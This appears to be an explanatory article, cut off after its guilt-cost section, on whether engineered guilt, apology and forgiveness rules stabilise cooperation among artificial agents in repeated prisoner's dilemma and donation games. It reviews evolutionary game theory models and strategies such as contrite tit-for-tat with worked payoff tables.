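# Can Engineered Guilt and Apology Stabilize Cooperation Among Artificial Agents?

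## Repeated dilemmas, mistakes, and what guilt and apology mean for an artificial agent

Engineered guilt is a rule that lowers an artificial agent's payoff after it wrongs another agent, and may also change what the agent does next. Researchers usually study it together with apology, a signal or payment from the wrongdoer to the victim, and forgiveness, the victim's return to cooperation. Agents that interact repeatedly can cooperate without a central authority, but a single mistake or a single agent that exploits the others can end that cooperation. Most research on guilt as a remedy comes from evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that describes how strategies spread or die out in a population according to their payoffs.

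Two software agents, run by different companies, lend each other computing time overnight. Each loses 1 unit by running the other's job and gains 2 units when its own job is completed. Both follow the rule of helping tonight if the other helped last night. They help each other for weeks, until a disk fills up on agent A's side and B's job fails. The next night B refuses to help, while A, whose own job was completed, helps as usual. The night after that, A refuses in return, while B helps again. From then on they take turns punishing each other because of an accidental fault.

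A guilt rule would start with A, which would register its own failure, take a penalty and send B an apology, perhaps with some compensation. If B has a rule for accepting apologies, it would carry on as before. Determining whether such a rule benefits anyone, and whom, requires a precisely defined game.

### Two games and the effect of repetition

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In the donation game, a special case, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. The overnight exchange is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

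| What the player does and meets | Symbol | Prisoner's dilemma | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator (temptation) | T | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperates with a cooperator (reward) | R | 2 | 1 |
| Defects on a defector (punishment) | P | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates with a defector (sucker's payoff) | S | 0 | −1 |

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 in its model of guilty apology. *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) uses 2, 1, 0 and −1 in most of its worked cases. The second set is the first with 1 subtracted from every payoff, so switching moves changes a player's payoff by the same amount in both games.

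In a single round, defection yields 1 more than cooperation whatever the other player does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. For the repeated game, theorists also require that 2R exceed T + S. Otherwise players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily. Both games meet this condition, so the two feuding agents above do worse by alternating than they would by cooperating steadily.

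Repetition changes the calculation because a player can base its next move on what the other did. If each round is followed by another with probability w, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1−w), or 20 when w = 0.95. Tit-for-tat, the rule in the overnight exchange, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every remaining round.

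With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and w = 0.95, an agent that always cooperates against a grim trigger can expect 2 points in each of 20 rounds, or 40 in total. An agent that always defects can expect 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the 19 expected rounds after it, or 22 in total. Cooperation scores higher whenever w is above one half. Below that, the encounter is too short for the later points lost by defecting to outweigh the one point gained in the first round.

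### Two kinds of mistake

Those sums assume that agents always do what they intend and always see what happened. Either assumption can fail. In an execution error, an agent means to cooperate but defects, or the reverse. In a perception error, an agent cooperates but the other player records a defection.

Models differ in which errors they allow. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a paper on cooperation through reputation, allows intended cooperation to fail, for instance because the agent lacks the resources, but assumes that intended defection always succeeds. Rosenstock and O'Connor allow errors in both directions, with a chance of 1 in 100 per move in their main results. Two players make 40 moves in a 20-round encounter, so the chance of at least one error is about a third.

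A single such error between grim triggers sharply lowers both players' scores. Suppose that w = 0.95 and one of them defects by accident in the first round, with no further errors. The victim defects from the second round on, and the culprit responds by defecting from the third. Each can expect about 21 points from the encounter instead of 40.

The kind of error matters more for guilt than the error rate. An agent that checks the outcomes of its own actions can detect its execution errors, and a guilt rule can then respond to them. After a perception error, however, there may be no guilt to prompt an apology. If B misreads A's help as a refusal, A's record shows no wrongdoing, so A does not apologize. B then defects in what it takes to be retaliation, and a rule that excuses retaliation will not trigger guilt in B either. Guilt and apology are therefore mainly a remedy for execution errors,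 and a system whose agents often misread each other needs something else, such as better records or more lenience.

### How theorists judge a strategy

If one designer controlled every agent, that designer could program them all to cooperate. With several owners, each can switch to whatever earns more, so a mechanism for cooperation has to withstand such switching. Comparing the grim trigger with plain defection shows how theorists test for this. These are the two strategies' expected total payoffs in a long encounter and a short one, assuming no errors.

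| Who meets whom | w = 0.95 (20 rounds expected) | w = 0.6 (2.5 rounds expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger against grim trigger | 40 | 5 |
| Defector against grim trigger | 22 | 4.5 |
| Grim trigger against defector | 19 | 1.5 |
| Defector against defector | 20 | 2.5 |

**Evolutionary stability.** A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few agents with a different strategy cannot displace it. The usual check is whether the strategy earns more against itself than the newcomer earns against it. The grim trigger passes this check against defectors in both columns, by 40 to 22 and by 5 to 4.5. Defection also passes against grim triggers, by 20 to 19 and by 2.5 to 1.5. Unconditional cooperation fails, since at w = 0.95 a lone defector among cooperators earns 60 points to their 40. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's larger model, which includes errors, unconditional defection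 is likewise always stable and unconditional cooperation never is. Showing that a guilty strategy is stable therefore does not show that a population would reach it.

Of two strategies, the **risk-dominant** one earns more on average against an even mix of both. In the long encounter, the grim trigger is risk-dominant, averaging 29.5 points to defection's 21. Defection is risk-dominant in the short encounter, by 3.5 points to 3.25, even though the grim trigger is still stable there. Pereira and colleagues explain that, in a large population, risk dominance determines whether a single newcomer with strategy A is more likely to take over a population of B than a single newcomer with B is to take over a population of A.

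A strategy's **basin of attraction** is the set of starting mixes from which the population ends up using it. If only these two strategies compete and the one that earns more spreads, the grim trigger takes over in the long encounter when it starts with more than about 5% of the population, and in the short encounter when it starts with more than two thirds. When more strategies compete, researchers estimate basins by simulation. Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated 10,000 populations.

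**Imitation.** Many of the guilt models describe step by step how strategies spread. An agent with payoff f_A looks at another with payoff f_B and copies its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where β, the strength of imitation, sets how far payoffs matter, and e is here the base of natural logarithms. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. At β = 1, the value that Pereira and colleagues use, an agent copies another that earns 1 unit more with a probability of about 73%. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, use the same rule and the same value. Both groups add rare random switches of strategy, so that the population never gets stuck for good. For populations in which everyone can meet everyone, they then calculate what share of the time each strategy has the whole population to itself.

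All of these tests assume that strategies spread by earning more. This is a reasonable model of companies copying each other's software, but less so of a single neural network in training. A strategy that spreads well through imitation may still be hard for a network to learn.

### Guilt, apology and forgiveness as rules

For an artificial agent, guilt is a rule about its own conduct. After an action it counts as wrong, the agent subtracts γ from its own payoff and may change its behaviour. In the explicit models, the agent also keeps a count of its wrongs and must act when the count reaches a threshold. This definition leaves open which actions count as wrong, and much depends on that. Non-social guilt follows every defection by the agent, while social guilt follows a defection only if the other player behaved well or also shows guilt. Social guilt also reduces the agent's payoff by s, for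 signalling its own guilt and observing that of others.

An apology goes to the other party and costs the apologiser an amount k, whether or not the victim receives any of it. In earlier models of apology the victim received a payment, but in the model by Pereira and colleagues the victim gains nothing, and the apology serves only as an honest sign of guilt.

Forgiveness is a rule by which the victim resumes cooperating after the other player has defected. The rule may require an apology, or it may be unconditional.

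Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone strategy combines these parts. An agent using it plays the grim trigger, apologises after an accidental defection, and resumes cooperating with anyone who apologises. In the earlier example, with an accident in the opening round at w = 0.95, the victim's expected total is now 38 points instead of about 21. The culprit's is 41 − k, where k is the number of points it loses by apologising. If k is less than 1, the culprit does better than the 40 points it would have had without the accident, and an agent could try to get the same gain by defecting on purpose. So k has to be large enough to remove that gain.

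Rosenstock and O'Connor also point out that apologising and accepting apologies need not go together. They compare doing both to a secret handshake, a signal that earns trust only from those who know it, and they leave open how the two became linked in people. A designer can link them by building both into the same agent, but agents from other developers may still send apologies and ignore the ones they receive.

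### What guilt is supposed to do

People who feel guilt, or expect to, behave differently at several points, and an engineered version might copy any of them.

Guilt can deter defection only if the agent anticipates it when deciding what to do. In the donation game, an agent that subtracts γ from the payoff of a defection values exploiting a cooperator at 2 − γ and cooperating at 1, so any γ above 1 removes the temptation to exploit. Anticipated guilt does not prevent accidental defections, because the agent already meant to cooperate.

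After an agent does something wrong, guilt can prompt it to repair the harm by apologising, offering compensation or changing its behaviour. The agent does not need foresight for this, but it has to notice what it did.

Other agents can also use an agent's guilt to predict how it will behave. Pereira, Han and colleagues argue in *Guilt for Non-Humans* that a guilt-prone agent's promises are more trustworthy, and that a show of guilt may reassure others that a defection was unintended. This works only if the guilt is visible and agents without it find it hard or unprofitable to imitate.

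A mechanism can do one of these jobs and fail at another. For example, Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone strategy repairs and signals, but it does not have to deter defection, because the agents that use it already intend to cooperate. Evidence that it restores cooperation after accidents is only weak evidence about whether a guilt cost would restrain an agent that intends to defect.

None of these rules requires an agent to feel anything, and none of the models is evidence that it does. Pereira and colleagues treat emotions as strategies in an abstract game, with no particular body or felt quality ("sans specific embodiment nor subjective quale"). Rosenstock and O'Connor likewise call guilt-proneness a behavioural strategy, the one a person who felt guilty would follow.

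### Where the idea came from, and what the models can establish

The idea started as an explanation of human guilt. The biologist Robert Trivers, whose 1971 work on reciprocal altruism Pereira and colleagues take as a starting point, speculated that guilt evolved because it makes defection less attractive, since a cheat gains materially but suffers for it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank observed that a blush may give away a lie, but that being a known blusher can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* as describing guilt as a commitment device that holds a person back when cool calculation favours cheating.

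In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) reject the game theory behind Frank's account and consider how much of the account can survive without it. In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2016) objects on empirical grounds that guilt, unlike fear or anger, has no standard facial expression or posture for others to see, and concludes that people can fake it at least to some extent. The problem is worse for software, because its apology is usually a message that any agent can send.

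O'Connor also gives the clearest account of what a game can establish about an emotion, in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019). A game contains players, strategies and payoffs but no feelings, so O'Connor starts with evidence about people. She chooses a psychological trait, finds out which behaviours it causes, uses models to see when those behaviours benefit the individual, and returns to the evidence to refine the model. If a behaviour is beneficial under some condition, and guilt causes that behaviour in humans, then the same condition favours guilt. The conclusions are conditional, such as "if agents interact for long enough, guilt benefits the individual". They do not show that guilt is necessary, since anything else that caused the same behaviour would bring the same benefit.

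Part of this difficulty disappears for someone who builds agents, because the builder needs only the behaviour and can program it directly, without inferring a psychology behind it. The other part gets harder. Humans do feel guilt, so a model of its evolution only has to explain how it could have arisen. A designer has to decide whether to use guilt at all, and if plain lenience or a better error log produces the same cooperation more efficiently, the models give no reason to prefer guilt.

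### Letters that change meaning between papers

Authors in this field reuse a few letters for different quantities. The most confusing is c, which stands for the cost of cooperating in the donation game and the cost of an apology in Rosenstock and O'Connor.

| Quantity | Letter here | Pereira and colleagues | Cimpeanu and colleagues | Rosenstock and O'Connor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cooperating | c | c | c | none |
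| Guilt cost | γ | γ | γ | none |
| Monitoring cost | s | none | γ_s | none |
| Apology cost | k | none | none | c, or d for fakers |
| Chance of an execution error per move | e | none | none | a |
| Chance of another round | w | none (fixed number of rounds, Ω) | none (fixed number of rounds, Ω) | n |
| Chance that a victim accepts a fake apology | q | none | none | p |

A faker is an agent that defects, apologises to regain trust, and defects again. The monitoring cost, s, is unrelated to the sucker's payoff, S. In Cimpeanu and colleagues, p is the probability of imitation and k is the number of agents that use a given strategy.

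## Checking whether forgiveness alone is enough

Agents whose cooperation breaks down by accident may not need guilt or apology. Their designer can make victims retaliate less often, or make culprits accept retaliation without retaliating in turn. Neither change requires agents to send messages or penalize themselves. Game theorists developed most of these strategies in the 1980s and 1990s as improvements on tit-for-tat.

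### What one error does to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the code of the 63 programs in the larger tournament and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. But none of the replays included errors in carrying out a move or in observing the other program's move.

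Once errors are possible, a single error by A starts the same feud as in the overnight exchange of computing time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the feud proceeds as follows.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by accident | cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | cooperates, copying B | defects, copying A | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | defects, copying B | cooperates, copying A | 3 | 0 |
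| 4 | cooperates, copying B | defects, copying A | 0 | 3 |

Each agent now averages 1.5 points a round instead of 2, and only another error can end the feud. While the two alternate, the rule has one agent defect and the other cooperate in each round. If the agent due to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and the feud ends. If the agent due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another error restarts the alternation.

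When errors are rare, each phase lasts about 1/(2e) rounds, where e is each agent's error rate per round, because either agent can slip. If e is 1 in 100, that is 50 rounds. Every error during mutual cooperation or mutual defection leads to alternation, and an error during alternation leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability. In the long run, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating, and each agent averages (T + R + P + S)/4, which is again 1.5. This average doesn't depend on the error rate. More reliable agents take longer to make their first error, which helps a lot in an encounter of 20 rounds but doesn't change the average in an endless one.

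### Forgiving at random

The simplest repair is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after its partner defects it still cooperates with probability g. In 1985 Per Molander analysed this kind of generosity. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations whose agents make random errors, and the philosopher Patrick Grim reports that generous tit-for-tat eventually took over, rather than tit-for-tat.

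An agent can exploit generosity in two ways, and each sets a limit on g. It can defect once and then cooperate, in which case it gains T − R now and loses R − S in the next round if the victim retaliates. In a long encounter, this has no net gain on average as long as g is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). The agent can also defect in every round, for an average payoff of gT + (1 − g)P. This is no better than mutual cooperation as long as g is at most (R − P)/(T − P). The highest safe value of g is the smaller of these two limits.

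With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both limits equal 1/2. With the payoffs in Axelrod's tournaments, 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent should forgive at most a third of defections. The agent can forgive less in a shorter encounter, because the encounter may end before it retaliates. At w = 0.95, the limit in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game falls from 50% to about 47%.

Feuds between two generous agents end quickly because each retaliation gives the other side a new chance to forgive. In a long encounter, an accident leads to an average of (1 − g)/g retaliations, which is one at g = 1/2 and nine at g = 1/10. But a generous agent forgives deliberate defection as often as it forgives accidents. At g = 1/2, an unconditional defector earns 2 points a round from it, as much as an honest partner would, while the generous agent earns half a point. A designer who expects exploiters has to choose a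 lower g and accept longer feuds. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) finds more broadly that the strategies that do best among themselves under noise are generally the most forgiving and are also easier to exploit.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that another simple rule, Pavlov, did unexpectedly well in their evolutionary simulations. Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, keeps its move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

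When A defects by accident, A earns 3 and B earns 0, so A keeps defecting and B switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes in the third round.

The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it punishes a defector only lightly. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) show in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* that the rule is evolutionarily stable only if T + wP is less than R + wR. When T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and w = 0.95, the sums are 3.95 and 3.90, so the condition narrowly fails. It fails at every other w below 1 too, and the same is true with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Win-stay, lose-shift also does badly against unconditional defectors, because it cooperates in every other round.

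### Contrition as guilt without a message

Contrite tit-for-tat makes the agent at fault responsible for repairing cooperation. The economist Robert Sugden proposed it in 1986, and Robert Boyd analysed it further in 1989. Each agent has a good or bad standing, which both agents track. Cooperating always puts an agent in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and the other agent was in bad standing. An agent following the strategy defects only in that case.

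After A defects by accident, A is in bad standing and B is not. In the next round, B defects, as the rule permits, and A restores its standing by cooperating. Because B's defection was justified, A does not retaliate, and both cooperate from the third round on.

This is guilt expressed by action alone. As in the definition of engineered guilt, A registers its own wrong, loses points for it and behaves differently as a result, but it sends no apology and subtracts no γ. It loses the points in the game itself, by earning 0 in a round in which it would otherwise have earned 2. B gets 3 points in that round, which compensates it for A's wrong.

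The table below shows what several rules yield with the 3, 2, 1, 0 payoffs and w = 0.95 if one agent defects by accident in the first round and no other error follows. Without the accident, each agent could expect 40 points. An explanation of the TFT-ATFT rule follows the table.

| Rule that both agents use | What follows the accident | Culprit's total | Victim's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | the victim defects once alone, then both defect for good | 21.05 | 20.90 |
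| Tit-for-tat | they take turns defecting | 30.77 | 29.23 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g ≈ 0.47 | they take turns defecting until one forgives | 40.00 | 38.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | both defect once | 40.05 | 37.05 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | the victim defects once | 39.10 | 38.95 |
| TFT-ATFT | both defect once, then the victim defects once alone | 38.25 | 37.95 |
| Grim trigger with an apology costing k | cooperation resumes at once | 41 − k | 38.00 |

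A contrite culprit ends up with less than 40 points. An agent therefore gains nothing by defecting on purpose and then acting contrite, so the victim does not need to know whether the defection was an accident. A contrite pair earns 78.05 points in total. An apologising pair earns 79 − k if the k points the culprit gives up go to nobody. Since k must exceed 1 to make deliberate defection unprofitable, this total is slightly lower than the contrite pair's. If the culprit gives the k points to the victim instead, the pair keeps all 79, about one more than under contrition.

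Contrition also holds up against competitors. Boerlijst and colleagues report Sugden's result that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable when agents occasionally make execution errors, and note that it can invade a population of defectors as effectively as tit-for-tat can. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift can invade only after other strategies have made conditions favorable. They also simulated populations that started with only defectors and received random new strategies, with an execution error in 1 of every 1,000 moves. With a temptation payoff of 5.5 and other payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, contrite tit-for-tat or its close relatives took over in 79 of 100 runs. Lowering the temptation payoff to 3.5 reduced that to 71. These simulations make the optimistic assumption that every strategy can read both players' standing correctly and without any loss of payoff.

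Agents need a separate record of standing because, as Boerlijst and colleagues point out, an agent cannot always work it out from a fixed number of past moves. In a long series of alternating defections, only the agent that defected first is in the wrong, and the first defection may lie further back than the agent remembers. A program can store the standing, but both programs have to store the same one.

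Later researchers looked for a rule that avoids judging the other player. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) introduced TFT-ATFT, in which each agent corrects only its own errors. The agent normally plays tit-for-tat. If it defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, it does the opposite of the other player's last move until cooperation resumes, then returns to tit-for-tat. Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek trace this recovery in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* and reduce the rule to four internal states. Recovery takes one round longer than with contrite tit-for-tat, and the pair loses almost two more points, but the rule needs no record of standing and other players cannot exploit it by defecting repeatedly.

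### Partners that follow other rules

So far both agents have used the same rule, but a designer can arrange this only among their own agents. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), the three were run against all 63 programs from Axelrod's larger tournament, with a 1% error rate. Generous and contrite tit-for-tat did well, and win-stay, lose-shift did poorly. Wu and Axelrod concluded that generosity is highly effective against players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition is even better against players that have.

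Against plain tit-for-tat, which has not adapted, contrition repairs only the contrite agent's own mistakes. If the contrite agent defects by mistake, it accepts the retaliation and cooperation resumes. If the tit-for-tat agent defects by mistake, the contrite agent retaliates, as its rule allows, and the tit-for-tat agent copies that defection instead of accepting it. The contrite agent counts this as a new wrong, so the retaliation continues. A generous agent will eventually end such a cycle, whichever side started it.

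Two rules that each correct errors perfectly when played against themselves can also fail to do so when played against each other. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that win-stay, lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat each average R/3 + 2(S + T + P)/9 when they play each other. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, that is about 1.56 points a round, only slightly more than two plain tit-for-tat players get. Developers who want their agents to recover from errors with each other's agents would do better to agree on one rule than to search separately for the best one.

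It also matters whether players take turns or move simultaneously. When they take turns, all of the simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues end in contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) favours a different rule for turn-taking, which retaliates once and then tries to cooperate again. As errors become more frequent, that rule's share of the population shrinks, and the population becomes much less likely to settle on cooperation at all.

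### What people do when moves go wrong

People who cannot exchange messages rely heavily on patience. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants play repeated donation games for money. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and in the main treatments the computer reversed 1 move in 8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but for the other player they saw only the move that resulted, so they could not tell whether it was intended. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to the replication atlas of FORRT, a network for reproducible research.

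Cooperation depended heavily on the ratio of benefit (b) to cost (c). When b was 1.5 times c, defecting in every round was the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated in 32% of rounds. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and they cooperated in 49%, 61% and 59% of rounds, respectively. The easiest check for a designer is whether the payoffs and error rate allow a cooperative equilibrium. If they don't, more forgiveness will not produce one, and only a mechanism that changes the payoffs or the information could help.

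Where cooperation was possible, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, versus 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best fitted the later games, and the most common cooperative ones waited for two or three defections before retaliating. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even at the ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium.

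Patient strategies did well, but their advantage depended on the stakes. Against the mix of strategies in use at the ratio of 4, retaliating only after two defections in a row earned about 29.7 points per encounter, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for unconditional defection. At the ratio of 2, which is also the ratio in the overnight exchange of computing time, the best strategy in use earned 9.03 and unconditional defection earned 8.53. A strategy that nobody used, defecting in the first round and then behaving patiently, would have earned 9.54 at that ratio by exploiting the others' tolerance.

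The experiment provides good evidence for lenience but almost none for contrition. Contrite tit-for-tat was not among the 20 strategies, although participants knew about their own slips and could have accepted retaliation for them.

### When both players think themselves innocent

Contrition fails after a perception error. Suppose that two contrite agents are cooperating and A misreads B's cooperation as a defection.

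| Round | What they do | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both cooperate | B has wronged A | nobody has done wrong |
| 2 | A defects, B cooperates | A's defection was justified | A has wronged B |
| 3 | A cooperates, B defects | B has wronged A again | B's defection was justified |
| 4 | A defects, B cooperates | A's defection was justified | A has wronged B again |

Each agent follows the rule correctly according to its own record, so neither ever records itself as being in bad standing, and neither shows contrition. They again earn 1.5 points a round.

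Rules that ignore blame do better here. Generous tit-for-tat forgives an imagined defection as readily as a real one. Win-stay, lose-shift also recovers. A defects because it believes the moves differed, both defect in the next round, and then both cooperate. To make that rule more stable, Boerlijst and colleagues designed Prudent Pavlov, which defects for two rounds after an error instead of one. It recovers from both kinds of error, and with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 it is stable whenever w is above about 0.62. However, the extra round of defection lowers the pair's earnings to about 75.3 points after one accident at w = 0.95, compared with 78.05 for a contrite pair. The rule also exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally.

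An agent can also try to judge whether the other player's move was intentional. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program called Derived Belief Strategy, which models the other player's habits from past moves. When a move breaks a well-established habit, the program treats it as a probable accident and changes its model only if the break recurs. The program came first in the tournament with 5% noise reported in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), ahead of strategies trained by machine learning. It works only if the partner has regular habits and there are enough rounds to learn them, so it offers little protection early in an encounter.

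### When an apology adds information

An explicit apology is worth considering when the culprit knows something that would change the victim's next move and that the victim cannot infer from the moves so far. If both agents are contrite and share an accurate log, the victim already knows who did wrong, and contrition makes the cause irrelevant. An apology can then save only the single round of retaliation, so it must reduce the pair's payoff by less than that round would.

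The case for apology is stronger when the victim's rule gives the culprit no chance to show contrition. A grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, even if the culprit accepts punishment, so an apology can preserve cooperation only if it arrives before the next round and the victim's rule makes an exception for it. Apology can also help in short encounters, where there may be no later round to make amends, and in exchanges where one retaliation does far more damage than the original failure. In all these cases, the victim also needs a reason to believe the apology.

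After a perception error, the accused agent does not know that the other has recorded a defection. The useful message therefore comes from the agent that believes it was wronged, which reports what it saw so that the two can compare logs before either retaliates. An apology makes sense only once they agree on who made the mistake.

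## Choosing when an agent should feel guilty

An agent can apologise only for something it has registered as a wrong, so its designer has to decide which of its actions count as wrongs. Pereira and colleagues modelled two rules. Under the more obvious one, agents felt guilty after every defection of their own, and they lost to agents that felt no guilt, however much the guilt reduced their payoff.

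### A counter, a threshold and a cost

An agent's count of its wrongs, g, starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each wrong. When the count reaches the agent's threshold, G, the agent can relieve its guilt by apologising or, if it has no way to apologise, by punishing itself. Either act reduces its payoff by γ and the count by 1.

Most of the analysis uses only two extreme thresholds. With an infinite G an agent never feels guilty, and with G = 0 it feels guilty after a single wrong. Pereira and colleagues combine these thresholds with different ways of playing:

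- The plain cooperator always cooperates and never feels guilty.
- The plain defector always defects and never feels guilty.
- The guilty defector feels guilty and pays γ, but keeps defecting.
- The reformer defects in the first round, feels guilty, pays γ and cooperates from then on.

They also include a cooperator that is capable of guilt. Since it never defects, it behaves exactly like the plain cooperator.

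The model includes the guilty defector because an agent can accept a penalty each time it defects and keep defecting. A guilt rule therefore has to work against two rivals, one that ignores guilt and one that accepts the penalty without changing its behavior.

### Guilt after every defection

Guilt is non-social in the first version of the model. An encounter lasts 10 rounds and uses the payoffs of the overnight exchange (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1). The table gives the average points per round for the agent in the left-hand column.

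| Agent | Against plain cooperator | Against plain defector | Against guilty defector | Against reformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Plain defector | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Guilty defector | 2 − γ | −γ | −γ | 1.8 − γ |
| Reformer | 1.1 − γ/10 | −0.9 − γ/10 | −0.9 − γ/10 | 0.9 − γ/10 |

When a reformer meets a plain defector, both defect in the first round and earn nothing. The reformer then loses γ points and cooperates for the other nine rounds, losing 1 point in each, while the defector gains 2 points in each. Over the ten rounds, the reformer averages −0.9 − γ/10 points per round and the defector averages 1.8.

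Plain defectors also get a higher payoff among reformers than reformers do, 1.8 against 0.9 − γ/10. Changing γ cannot help, because the reformer would lose both comparisons even if γ were 0. Defectors profit from its reform much as they profit from unconditional cooperation, but one round later. Pereira and colleagues calculate that the population consists of plain defectors essentially all the time, whether γ is 0.5, 1.1 or 10.

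### Guilt that depends on the other player

In the second version guilt is social, so an agent feels it only towards a player that cooperated or also shows guilt. The reformer feels no guilt towards a defector that shows none, and keeps defecting. Making guilt social changes only three payoffs.

| Pairing | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer against plain defector | −0.9 − γ/10 | 0 |
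| Plain defector against reformer | 1.8 | 0 |
| Guilty defector against plain defector | −γ | 0 |

A plain defector now gains nothing from a reformer. A lone reformer among plain defectors loses nothing, because it acts as they do. Two reformers can earn 0.9 − γ/10 a round from each other. The grim trigger has more difficulty getting established, because it loses a point to each defector it meets. Social guilt thus allows cooperation to start in a population of defectors, provided that agents can see each other's guilt. In this model, watching for guilt does not reduce an agent's payoff.

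The trigger is also circular, because each reformer should feel guilty only if the other does. Two reformers both defect in the first round, and the payoffs assume that both feel guilty. If each program waited for the other to show guilt, neither would reform, so a designer would have to make them signal simultaneously or disclose in advance that they carry the rule. Disclosure would make the mechanism similar to a secret handshake, which Rosenstock and O'Connor compare to their guilt-prone strategy.

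### The limits on the guilt cost

Social guilt protects reformers from plain defectors but not from guilty ones. A guilty defector shows the required guilt, so the reformer cooperates with it for nine rounds and never retaliates. Only the guilt cost, γ, can make this defection unprofitable. Against a reformer, a guilty defector earns 1.8 − γ, while another reformer earns 0.9 − γ/10. The second reformer therefore earns more than the guilty defector when γ is above 1.

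The cost also has an upper limit. If γ is above 9, two reformers earn less than nothing from each other and would do better as plain defectors. Pereira and colleagues derive the limits from risk dominance, for an encounter of Ω rounds:

(T + P − R − S)/2 < γ < (Ω − 1)(R − P).

In the donation game this becomes c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c). A guilty defector saves c each time it defects, so γ has to exceed c to make defection a net loss. A reformer loses γ once and then gains b − c in each remaining round, so a longer encounter can make reform worthwhile at a higher γ. If b − c = 1, the upper limit rises from 9 with 10 rounds to 99 with 100.

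In *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues explain that the lower limit ensures guilt is strong enough to encourage agents to change their behaviour. But agents in the model don't weigh the guilt cost γ before they act. Whatever its value, reformers reform and guilty defectors keep defecting. The cost only determines which of them other agents copy, so the limits don't show how strongly guilt would deter an agent that anticipates it.

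### Entry by plain cooperators

The range from 1 to 9 makes the mechanism look more robust than it is, because it covers only the two kinds of defector. Against a reformer, a plain cooperator earns 0.8 a round and another reformer earns 0.9 − γ/10. Against a plain cooperator, another plain cooperator earns 1 and a reformer earns 1.1 − γ/10. Once γ exceeds 1, plain cooperators therefore earn (γ − 1)/10 more per round than reformers against either opponent.

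This result also depends on whether γ exceeds c. When it does, each defection that causes guilt is a net loss. This penalizes the guilty defector, which defects in every round, but also the reformer, which defects once. Cimpeanu and colleagues find the same conflict in their later model, where reformers are risk-dominant over plain cooperators under the reverse of the condition that makes them risk-dominant over socially guilty defectors.

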